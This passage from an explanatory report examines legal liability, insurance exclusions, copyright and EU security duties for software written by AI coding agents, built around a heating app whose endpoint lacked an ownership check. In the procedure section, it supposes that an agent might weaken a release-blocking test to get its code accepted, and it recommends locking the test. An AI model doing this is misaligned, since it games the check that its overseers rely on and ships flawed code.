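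AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. The family would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and a careful company could still win. The law may not be needed in a case like this one, because a company that sells a faulty app has never been able to avoid liability by blaming the tool it used to write the app. The law matters more for agents that act unsupervised, such as one that deletes a customer's database. A company could also argue that the law does not cover the heating case, because ordinary code, not an AI, switched off the heating. But a company that argued this could no longer claim that an AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the defense the law forbids.

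### The lack of precedents

No court could have ruled on a product under the PLD yet, because the directive does not apply to anything released before December 9, 2026. The best-known American cases are only analogies. The Character.AI case is about what a chatbot told a boy, and the Delta case is about an update that its maker allegedly did not test properly. Neither outcome depended on whether a person or a model wrote the code.

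Future cases may not depend on who wrote the code either. The family can win under the PLD without mentioning the agent, and their lawyer has little reason to complicate a simple claim with it. Authorship is more likely to become an issue when somebody sues the tool vendor, or when a company defends itself against a negligence claim by describing how it checked the agent's work. The PLD requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database, so any European rulings on authorship should be easy to find.

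## Contracts, insurance and copyright in generated code

The landlord company cannot use the PLD, but it can sue the heating company for negligence. If it wins, the heating company could try to recover part of the money from the vendor of the coding agent, from an outside firm if one built the feature, or from its own insurer. How much each owes depends mostly on contracts the landlord has never seen. Those contracts only shift the cost between businesses, since no contract can reduce what the heating company owes the family under the PLD.

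### What tool vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the model's output "as is". Anthropic does not promise that the output is accurate, complete or free of errors, and the customer must decide whether it suits the purpose and where a person should review it. If Anthropic is liable, it owes at most the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. These limits cover negligence and strict product liability, and they also apply to most claims by Anthropic against the customer.

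OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had the same 12-month cap and made customers solely responsible for evaluating the output. It was a little more generous than Anthropic's terms because the cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and because OpenAI promised that its services would work largely as documented. That promise could help a customer if the documentation described a security test that the agent did not run. A newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms.

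Suppose the heating company paid €3,000 for its agent over the past year and now owes the landlord €36,000. Even if it could prove that the vendor broke a promise, a liability cap of 12 months' fees would leave it with at least €33,000 of the bill. The company would more likely recover nothing, because the vendor promised nothing about the code.

Vendors offer customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. But the indemnities in Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and GitHub's Copilot brochure all concern intellectual property, mainly copyright and patents.

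| Vendor | Claims covered | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid use of the service, or its output, violates someone's intellectual property | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes or from combining the output with other technology |
| OpenAI | Using or distributing the output infringes someone's intellectual property | No cover where the customer modified the output, combined it with other companies' products or ignored OpenAI's filters |
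| GitHub | A Copilot suggestion infringes someone's intellectual property | The customer must have switched on a filter for code that matches public code |

None of these indemnities would pay for the landlord's burst pipes, because they cover only intellectual property claims. Microsoft's Copilot commitment apparently had the same limit, and the company was fairly open about it when it announced the commitment in 2023.

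Customers also indemnify vendors. Under the 2025 agreement, they had to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims about the customer's applications or content, and the cap did not limit this duty. If the family had sued OpenAI as the maker of a defective component, OpenAI could have tried to recover its losses from the heating company. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, requiring customers to cover claims about the data they supply and about use that breaks its rules.

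### Dividing the risk with a software supplier

A small company can rarely negotiate with Anthropic or OpenAI, but it can negotiate with a software firm it hires. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both suppliers and customers, proposed a way for them to divide the risk of work produced with AI in *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026). The supplier would be responsible for vulnerabilities in the code as delivered and tested, just as if an employee had written it. The customer would bear the risk if it ran the code in an untested environment or changed it without retesting it.

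Suppose the heating company had paid an outside firm €20,000 to build the remote-control feature, and the firm's developer had used the agent. The landlord spends €30,000 on pipes and floors and loses four months' rent at €1,500 a month, so the heating company owes the landlord €36,000. The contract limits the outside firm's total liability to its €20,000 fee. A stranger running a script against ten flats could cause ten such losses.

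| Situation | One flat: supplier / heating company | Ten flats: supplier / heating company |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the delivered code, €20,000 cap | €20,000 / €16,000 | €20,000 / €340,000 |
| Same flaw, separate €200,000 cap for security failures | €36,000 / €0 | €200,000 / €160,000 |
| Heating company removed the check later and did not retest | €0 / €36,000 | €0 / €360,000 |

The size of the liability cap matters as much as the rule about who is at fault. Morgan Lewis would leave ordinary defects under the general cap and make repairing the code the first remedy. Here the repair would be about two new lines of code, which would not cover the water damage to the floor. The firm suggests separate or higher caps for particular risks, such as copyright infringement and data protection. Property damage is not among its examples, so the heating company would have to ask for the €200,000 cap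 explicitly.

The supplier would probably also dispute that it was at fault. Morgan Lewis's proposal makes customers responsible for the instructions they supply, and the heating company never mentioned an ownership check. The company would answer that the code already let strangers in when it was delivered. Both could cite the proposal in good faith. They could avoid the dispute by adding an acceptance criterion that no user can change another user's home, which would also oblige somebody to test it.

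The exception for later changes could be very wide. A company that merges an agent's changes every day will soon have altered most of the code its supplier delivered, and it would need good version records to show that the faulty lines were there from the start. A fair contract would release the supplier only if the customer's change contributed to the loss.

### Which insurance might pay

Businesses usually buy several policies, each for a different kind of loss. General liability insurance, which often covers a company's products, pays for injuries and for damage to other people's property, so it is the obvious policy for the landlord's flat and the family's furniture. Professional insurance, which technology companies buy as "errors and omissions" cover, mostly pays when a customer loses money because the company did its work badly. Cyber insurance typically covers the costs of a data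 breach, such as restoring records and informing the people affected.

These policies can overlap. Privacy claims, for example, may fall under any of the three, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). The policies can also leave a gap, because many professional and cyber policies exclude physical damage to property. If the heating company's general liability policy does not pay for the flood, the other two may not either.

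### Exclusions for generative AI

Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for removing generative AI from general liability policies. It comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk whose forms many insurers use. There are three optional exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

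| Form | What it excludes when it arises out of generative AI | Would it affect the landlord's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | Possibly |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | No |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work | Possibly |

CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content, "including but not limited to text, images, audio, video or code".

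An insurer would argue that the flood arose out of such a system, because a model wrote the endpoint and nobody could have switched off the heating without it. Many US courts read "arising out of" broadly, and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI was only one of several causes. The heating company would reply that an ordinary program and a criminal caused the flood, months after the model wrote the endpoint. Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly when the wording is unclear. The insurer's reading would remove cover from almost any software company that uses a coding agent, which may be more than some insurers intend.

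No court seems to have decided the point. The insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applies, so the agent's session log could become evidence against the company that kept it. This gives the company a reason not to keep the log, even though it needs the log to find out what went wrong.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026 a lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. *Agent Liability and Insurance* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post that relies on other people's reports, lists Chubb, Travelers and three other large insurers as having filed for permission by April, and gives an approval rate above 80%. A filing only lets an insurer use a form, and doesn't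 show that the insurer has added it to any policy. In Australia, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* quotes a description of commercial insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions, also without a count.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' policies. It excludes claims arising from any use or development of AI, or from a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A software firm with this exclusion could lose cover under the policy most likely to pay when its code costs a customer money.

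Lam defends exclusions by arguing that, without them, insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Generated code gives insurers a particular reason to worry, since a model that repeats a mistake could bring claims from many policyholders in the same month. Some insurers may still prefer to charge more for the risk than exclude it. Vaughan describes a specialist policy from Testudo that covers up to $9.25 million for each insured business. The examples of cover are copyright claims, injuries from following AI advice and losses from false statements, so a software company should ask whether the policy also covers vulnerabilities.

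### Whether anyone owns generated code

Copyright normally belongs to the author or the author's employer. If no person shaped the code, it may belong to nobody, in which case a competitor who obtained it could copy it freely.

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report on copyright and artificial intelligence that copyright protects only human authorship, and that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current systems. A detailed prompt mostly conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. People can still own the copyright in what they write themselves, their creative changes to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated parts. The report does not bind courts, but in March 2025 a federal appeals court also held that a work needs a human author to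 be copyrighted.

On this view, the heating developer's one-sentence request gave the company no copyright in the endpoint. The company may own the structure of the whole app if its developers designed it. The vendors' contracts do not change this. Anthropic transfers to the customer only the rights it has in the output, "if any".

British law is more favourable to the company. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and protection lasts 50 years. That could be the heating company, though the tool vendor also made many of the arrangements. Courts have hardly tested the rule, and in late 2024 the UK government consulted on abolishing it. EU law protects a program only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, which seems closer to the American position.

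The lack of copyright may matter less than it seems. Three lines that load a home and save its settings probably have too little creative content for protection, even if a person writes them. The endpoint also runs on the company's own server, where competitors cannot read it, and trade secret law can protect code that a company keeps confidential. The lack of copyright matters more to a company that publishes or sells its source code.

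Developers can strengthen their company's claim to own generated code by rewriting it creatively, but the company may then lose the vendor's indemnity against infringement claims. OpenAI's exception is especially broad because, read literally, it applies whenever the customer has modified the output or combined it with another company's product, which is true of nearly all commercial software. Anthropic's exception applies only to the extent that the infringement claim arises from the change or combination, so a customer who renamed two variables in a copied function would probably keep most of the indemnity.

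### When the output copies licensed code

Models sometimes reproduce code from their training data nearly word for word. Much of that code is open source, which anyone may use under certain conditions, most commonly that every copy keeps the author's name, copyright notice and licence. If the model leaves these out, the customer will not know there are conditions to meet. OpenAI warns in its service terms that generated code may be subject to such licences.

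The leading American case began in 2022, when programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. By 2026 three claims remained, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name. The DMCA claim attracted the programmers because the act allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proof of what the author lost.

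On September 16, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the programmers' DMCA claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). The court found that the programmers had shown enough risk of harm to bring a case, but reasoned that the tools do not remove copyright information because they create new works that never contained it. The judges refused to consider whether the companies had removed such information before training their models, because the programmers had not properly raised that argument.

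This ruling does not make copying lawful. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a trade group that filed a brief supporting GitHub, concedes that generated code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be evidence that somebody removed copyright information. The appeal did not cover the contract claims. In Vaughan-Nichols's *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (2026), the head of the Open Source Initiative says the lower court still has to decide whether the companies honoured the developers' licences.

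A regional court in Munich took a stricter view of copied output in November 2025, when it found OpenAI liable because ChatGPT had reproduced well-known song lyrics in answer to simple requests. The court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output, and it also treated lyrics memorised inside the model as copies. The judgment was not final, and it concerned song lyrics, which usually contain more protected expression than a short function does.

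Neither case protects a company that ships the copied code. If the heating company put a substantial copied function into its phone app, it would itself be distributing a copy, and in most legal systems it can infringe copyright without knowing it. If the function's licence is permissive, the company could add the missing notice, but under the GNU General Public License it might have to offer customers the app's source code or replace the function.

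A vendor's filter can catch some of this earlier. When Copilot's output matches public code, GitHub can show the developer the matching code, its source file and any licence it detected. Microsoft notes that the filter for blocking such matches does not work with every Copilot feature, so a company that relies on the indemnity should check which features its agent uses.

### Who is best placed to prevent the harm

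Many economists and lawyers think a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. Morgan Lewis similarly places risk with the party best able to understand and control it.

By this test, the vendors have a fairly good case for their disclaimers. A vendor does not know whether its agent is writing a recipe app or the controls of a heating system. The customer knows, and can test the code, limit its permissions and decide when to release it. If vendors had to pay for all damage caused by the code, customers would have less reason to check it. Vendors would also have to charge for the risk, so customers with harmless products would help pay for dangerous ones. A €3,000 subscription cannot support unlimited liability for damage that may appear years later. Anthropic's terms accordingly describe the limits as "an essential basis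 of the bargain".

For the missing ownership check, this argument mostly succeeds, because the heating company knew the rule and could easily have tested it.

The argument is weaker for flaws that a vendor can fix for everyone by changing the model or the harness. Under a 12-month cap, the vendor pays almost nothing if it doesn't fix such a flaw. Lost sales give it some incentive to do so, but buyers can't easily compare the security of different tools.

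Vendors could accept more liability without insuring every product. They could charge more for a promise that particular protections in the harness work as described, with a liability cap high enough to matter. They could also accept more liability for applications they host for people who cannot program.

Putting the cost on the heating company also works only if it can pay. If ten flats flood, the supplier's liability is capped at €20,000 and the insurer refuses the claim under an AI exclusion, the heating company owes €340,000 and may go bankrupt. The landlords or their building insurers would then bear most of the loss, although none of them could have tested the endpoint.

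## Legal security duties and published guidance for development teams

Liability law determines who pays after damage has occurred, but security law applies earlier, while a company is still building and selling its product. For software sold in Europe, the most important security law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024).

### Which software the Cyber Resilience Act covers

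The CRA covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission treats a downloaded phone app as such a product. The faulty endpoint runs on the company's server, but it also falls under the CRA because the law includes remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) uses a phone-controlled thermostat as an example.

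If the heating company sold no app or thermostat and offered the same controls only on a website, the CRA would probably not apply. The law firm CMS reads it as excluding applications used only in a browser. The family could still claim under the PLD, but the company would have no duty under the CRA to look for the flaw beforehand. The NIS 2 Directive sets security rules for cloud services, but mostly for medium-sized and large companies. Giving a family less protection because they use a browser seems hard to justify, since the missing check is on the server in both cases.

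The CRA's duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which it defines much as the PLD does. The preamble calls the requirements "technology-neutral", and the definition does not depend on who or what wrote the code. *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?*, a page by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, also concludes that the duties are the same for generated code.

The European Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), adopted on July 27, 2026, does not seem to discuss AI-generated code. The March draft had no section on the subject. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, mentions AI only to note that the Commission may later explain how the CRA and the EU's AI Act fit together. The guidance is not binding, but the authorities that enforce the CRA will probably follow it.

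### Duties before and after release

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product, write the assessment down and use it from planning to maintenance. The CRA's first annex requires, among other things, that the product have no known exploitable vulnerabilities on release and protect against unauthorised access. The heating company would have met the first requirement, because it did not know about the missing check, but would have failed the second.

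A risk assessment might have prevented the flaw. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should design products to resist attacks such as outsiders getting into the back-end systems and sending the product malicious commands. If the heating company had written down that a stranger might try to control somebody else's heating, the developer could have copied that sentence into the request to the agent. That could be the most useful sentence in the assessment, because developers often leave such rules out of their requests.

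According to Orrick, a company can't use its own tolerance for risk or the cost of treating a risk to justify leaving it untreated. The draft also rules out using warnings to users to make up for a badly designed product.

The CRA requires manufacturers to take care that other people's components, including free ones, do not make the product insecure. It does not state whether code written by an agent counts as such a component. The stricter rules for a manufacturer's own code should apply, because the draft guidance describes third-party components as things the manufacturer cannot redesign, and the heating company could edit every line of the endpoint. If the code did count as a third-party component, the company might argue that it only had to check the tool vendor's documentation. A package that the agent installs is clearly a third-party component, so the company must check it even if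 no employee chose it.

A manufacturer that continues to produce a product must also take account of changes in how it develops that product. Adopting an agent that triples the number of code changes looks like such a change. On this reading, the company should review its procedures when it adopts the agent rather than wait for the first incident, though no court seems to have considered the question.

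After release, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. It must provide free security updates, keep a list of the product's software components and give users a contact that is not only an automated tool. It must also test the product regularly. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough, so running the agent's temperature test every night would not satisfy this duty on its own.

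When a manufacturer finds a flaw in an open-source package, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, so a fix may help them more than another report would.

A company that merges changes every day also needs to know when an update counts as a new product. Under the CRA, an update counts if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. The remote control would probably count, as it would under the PLD. Adding the ownership check afterwards probably would not, since the consultancy Star gives a patch for faulty input checking as an example of one that doesn't.

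Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own compliance. The rules are stricter for products such as smart door locks and alarm systems, but probably not for a heating app. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The reporting deadlines

The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities has applied since September 11, 2026, including to products that were already on sale (Jones Day, 2026). This CRA duty is therefore the one that matters most to the heating company when the stranger attacks in January 2027.

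Suppose the family calls on a Monday morning, and at 3 p.m. a developer sees in the server's records that another account changed home 20417. According to the draft guidance, the time limit starts when the company has made a prompt first assessment and is reasonably certain that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability, which in this case is 3 p.m.

| Latest time | What the company must report |
|---|---|
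| Tuesday, 3 p.m. (24 hours) | An early warning, including the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. (72 hours) | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, what the company has done and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | The severity and impact, anything known about the attacker, and details of the remedy |

The company sends these reports through an online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. The deleted records probably make the attack a "severe incident" as well, which requires a separate final report within a month of the 72-hour notification. Under the GDPR, the company may also have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours.

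The company should record when it became certain that a flaw had been exploited, because it would need its own records to prove that it reported in time. The platform that opened in September does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

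If a customer had reported the missing check before anyone misused it, the company would not have had to report an exploited vulnerability. That duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher who demonstrates the flaw using two of their own accounts does not trigger the reporting deadline.

### The AI Act and American rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the models inside them. A program is not an AI system merely because a model wrote it, so the heating app, which follows fixed rules, falls outside the Act. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have duties under the Act as developers of general-purpose models.

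The AI Act could apply to the app if the company built a model into it. If it added a chatbot, the company would have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. An AI safety component used in managing a town's heating supply counts as high-risk, which brings many more duties. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk product can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the CRA.

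The heating company also uses an AI system at work, the coding agent. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required such companies to make sure their staff understood the AI systems they used. In November 2025 the Commission proposed weakening this duty.

The United States has no general law like the CRA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers or contradicts their promises. In 2011 it brought a case against Lookout Services, which held employees' personal data. According to the FTC, the company had not properly tested its web application for well-known flaws, and an outsider could get past the login screen by guessing web addresses. The login flaw closely resembles the heating flaw, and the FTC's reasoning did not depend on who had written the code.

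Rules introduced in 2022 required US federal agencies to collect signed statements from their software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed secure development practices from NIST. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew this requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. Depending on the agency, suppliers may still have to sign such a statement or provide a list of their software's components.

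### What voluntary guidance asks for

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a general set of recommended practices for any software team. Version 1.1, from 2022, was still the latest final version in April 2026, and *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft. OWASP publishes a more detailed list of testable requirements, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which reached version 5.0 in 2025.

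The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, wrote its guide specifically for coding assistants (OpenSSF, 2025). The German and French national cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published joint advice on coding assistants in 2024. The UK government and its National Cyber Security Centre published a general code of practice for software vendors in 2025.

| Guidance | What it asks a team to do | What it adds for generated code |
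|---|---|---|
| NIST's SSDF | Prepare staff and tools, protect the code from tampering, review and test it, and respond to vulnerabilities | Apparently no separate rules |
| OWASP's ASVS | Check an application against specific security requirements | No separate rules, but OWASP's 2025 Top 10 warns against trusting generated code too readily |
| OpenSSF's guide | Give the assistant short, relevant security instructions, then have it review and improve its answer | Written for this purpose |
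| BSI and ANSSI | Analyse the risks before adopting an assistant, and expand quality assurance as output grows | Written for this purpose; suggests marking generated code and recording the tools |
| UK code | Follow 14 principles for building, maintaining and communicating about software | Apparently no separate rules |

NIST also has a supplement on generative AI, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* describes the supplement as guidance on developing AI models. The general framework would be more relevant to a company that only uses a model to write a heating app.

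The ASVS is the most useful of these documents for the heating flaw. Even at its lowest level, it requires an application to let users access only the specific data items they have permission for, to prevent insecure direct object references. A tester would need to log in as a second user to check the app against this requirement.

OpenSSF's sample instructions are less exact on this point. They include "enforce role-based access checks where appropriate". The stranger and the family have the same role, ordinary customer, so an agent could follow that instruction and still let him in. Another instruction, to write tests that make sure code fails safely, might have led the agent to test with a second account. OpenSSF also advises teams to use only the sample instructions that apply to their project, because irrelevant ones can lead to unnecessary or incorrect code.

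To address the shortage of reviewers, the BSI and ANSSI recommend that companies expand their quality assurance teams to match developers' higher output. The heating company's manager failed to do this. Both agencies wrote before coding agents were common, but the need for larger quality assurance teams has grown since.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether teams that adopt any of these documents ship fewer vulnerabilities. OpenSSF says it bases its recommendations on expert opinion and the literature. Some individual measures have better support, such as the file of security checks in Deng and colleagues' replay experiment. But simply asking the agent to review its changes hardly helped in that experiment. OpenSSF's separate review step may work better because the assistant first lists the problems and then corrects them, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on it.

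OpenSSF does not generally recommend telling a model to act as a security expert, because in some experiments this did not help or made the code worse.

### How projects and companies set their own rules

The Linux kernel project's rules for coding assistants allow generated code, but the person submitting it must review all of it, check its licences and take full responsibility for it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it. An AI agent must not add that line. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the agent and the model version.

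Gentoo, another open-source project, distributes a version of Linux. In April 2024 its council banned contributions made with the help of language models and similar tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. The same year, the NetBSD operating system project adopted a policy of presuming that generated code is legally tainted and requiring written approval from its core team before anyone may add it.

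These bans spare reviewers some work and avoid doubts about copyright, but nobody can reliably detect generated code, so the bans depend on contributors' honesty. The kernel's rules also depend on honesty, though contributors have less reason to hide their use of an agent because disclosing it does not lead to rejection. A commercial company is in a stronger position because it can have its harness record the agent's involvement automatically.

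The software company Red Hat advises businesses to make developers responsible for AI-assisted code and to have managers enforce this in code reviews and after incidents. It also recommends standardising on approved tools and extending existing security rules to generated code. The advice is clear, but it could put too much blame on developers unless managers also answer for how much time they allow for review.

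### A procedure for the heating company

Together, these laws and recommendations suggest a procedure that a small company could follow, starting with sorting changes by the harm they could do. At the heating company, a change would be high-risk if it affected who can see or control a home, deleted data, handled keys or added a package. A new button colour would be low-risk.

The agent should not do the sorting, because an agent that does not account for who owns a home may also fail to flag the change as dangerous. The company could instead set a fixed rule requiring a full review of any change that adds an endpoint or uses the database of homes. A rule based on size would not work, since the faulty endpoint was only a few lines long.

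Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the company's 300 monthly changes are high-risk. If automatic checks handled the other 270, reviewers who used to handle 100 changes a month could spend about 3.3 times as long on each high-risk change (100 ÷ 30). The automatic checks would miss some flaws, so the company should occasionally review a random sample of the 270 and correct its sorting rule if necessary.

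Next, the company names the people responsible for the result. The developer who requests a change is responsible for that change, and the manager is responsible for giving reviewers enough time. At least one of them must have the power to stop a release, because otherwise naming them only assigns blame in advance.

For every high-risk change, the company keeps a provenance record:

```text
Change:        remote control of home settings
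Request:       "Let users change the temperature and other
               settings of their home from the app."
Written by:    agent and version, model version
Requested by:  developer's name
New packages:  none
Session log:   archive entry 412, keys removed
Approved by:   reviewer's name
Reviewed for:  who can call the endpoint, whose home it changes
Tests:         second-user test passed
Released in:   version 1.0
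```

The "Reviewed for" line shows what the reviewer looked at, so it is more informative than a name and a time of approval. If the company later learns that a certain model often leaves out ownership checks, it can use the record to find every high-risk change that model wrote and test those first. Session logs can contain passwords and keys, as the attack on Cursor showed, so the company should remove these before storing the logs and limit who can open the logs.

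The next step is to set checks that block a release if they fail. For the heating app, the most important one could look like this in simplified Python:

```python
def test_strangers_are_refused():
    for endpoint in endpoints_that_take_a_home_number():
        home = create_home(owner="first user")
        reply = endpoint.send(user="second user", home_id=home.id)
        assert reply.refused
        assert home.is_unchanged()
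```

The test gets its list of endpoints from the server, so it also covers any that an agent adds later. A person should decide the test's expected results, and the harness should prevent the agent from editing the test, because an agent trying to get its code accepted might weaken the test instead of fixing the endpoint.

The company also restricts the agent, which works on invented homes, has no access to the live database or permission to release anything, and needs approval to install a new package.

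Finally, the company prepares for an attack. It learns how to use the reporting platform and keeps backups and a record of which account changed which home. It also makes sure that somebody can start an investigation at the weekend, because the 24-hour deadline still applies then. It could practise once with an invented complaint and measure how long it takes to find the cause, return to the previous version and write the early warning.

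| Step | Legal duty in the EU | Recommended by | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort changes by risk | Assess the product's risks from December 2027, but no duty to sort each change | BSI and ANSSI recommend a risk analysis | None found |
| Name accountable people | No general duty under the CRA | Red Hat, Linux kernel | None found |
| Keep a provenance record | List of components and security documentation from December 2027, but no duty to record which model wrote what | BSI and ANSSI, Linux kernel | None found for security |
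| Give the agent security instructions | No | OpenSSF | About half as many known flaws returned in one experiment |
| Block release if a second user gets in | Suitable security and regular testing under the GDPR now, and under the CRA from December 2027 | OWASP, for the access rule | Would catch this flaw, but nobody has measured the effect across products |
| Limit the agent's access | Suitable protection of personal data under the GDPR | NIST, in general terms | None found for the security of the finished code |
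| Report exploited flaws | Since September 2026 | | Too new to measure |
| Repair flaws and supply updates | From December 2027 under the CRA | NIST | Removes a known flaw, but total effect not measured |

The security measures required by law are mostly not the ones with measured benefits. The instructions to the agent have the best experimental support, but no law specifically requires them. Reporting is mandatory, although nobody yet knows how many attacks it will prevent. Reports can still warn other companies while an attack is under way, a benefit that experiments on generated code would not measure.

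### Small firms and paperwork

The heating company might reasonably object that these rules suit a company with a legal department. It would have to read a long regulation, assess its risks and keep technical documents for at least ten years. A single attack could require reports under both the CRA and the GDPR. it-daily's *Cybersecurity Simplification Strategy* describes growing controversy in industry over the number of EU digital laws. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA's work with small firms found that more had heard of the CRA than could comply with it.

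The law lets small companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Authorities also cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they must still report. The Commission wrote its guidance with small firms in mind and included 67 practical examples. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the final version also reduces the risk that routine security repairs will cause disproportionate work. The Center was writing for an industry coalition that had asked for such changes.

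A small company can also keep its own procedure short. If a provenance record takes five minutes and the company keeps one only for its 30 high-risk changes a month, the records take two and a half hours a month. The second-user test takes perhaps an afternoon to write and then runs automatically. A company that lacks the resources for this probably also lacks the resources to control the heating of 20,000 homes. If the check is left out and a family's pipes burst, the damage is the same whatever the company's size.

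A more serious objection is that rules reward companies for good documents instead of secure products. The heating company could write a good risk assessment, record every model version and still release the faulty endpoint. The White House made a similar complaint about the signed statements that federal suppliers had to provide, calling the process burdensome and unproven. The objection has some force because there are no controlled tests of the major frameworks.

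But the company needs some of these records itself. Without the request and the session log, it can't find out whether the developer forgot to state the ownership rule or the agent didn't follow it. A court may also order the company to disclose both if the family sue under the PLD. The company should drop any line in its form that has never affected a review, a test or a repair, because filling it in is wasted work.

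Authorities could reduce the incentive to produce paperwork by testing products themselves. An inspector who reads the heating company's risk assessment learns what the company meant to do, but could find the missing check in a few minutes by testing the product with two ordinary customer accounts.
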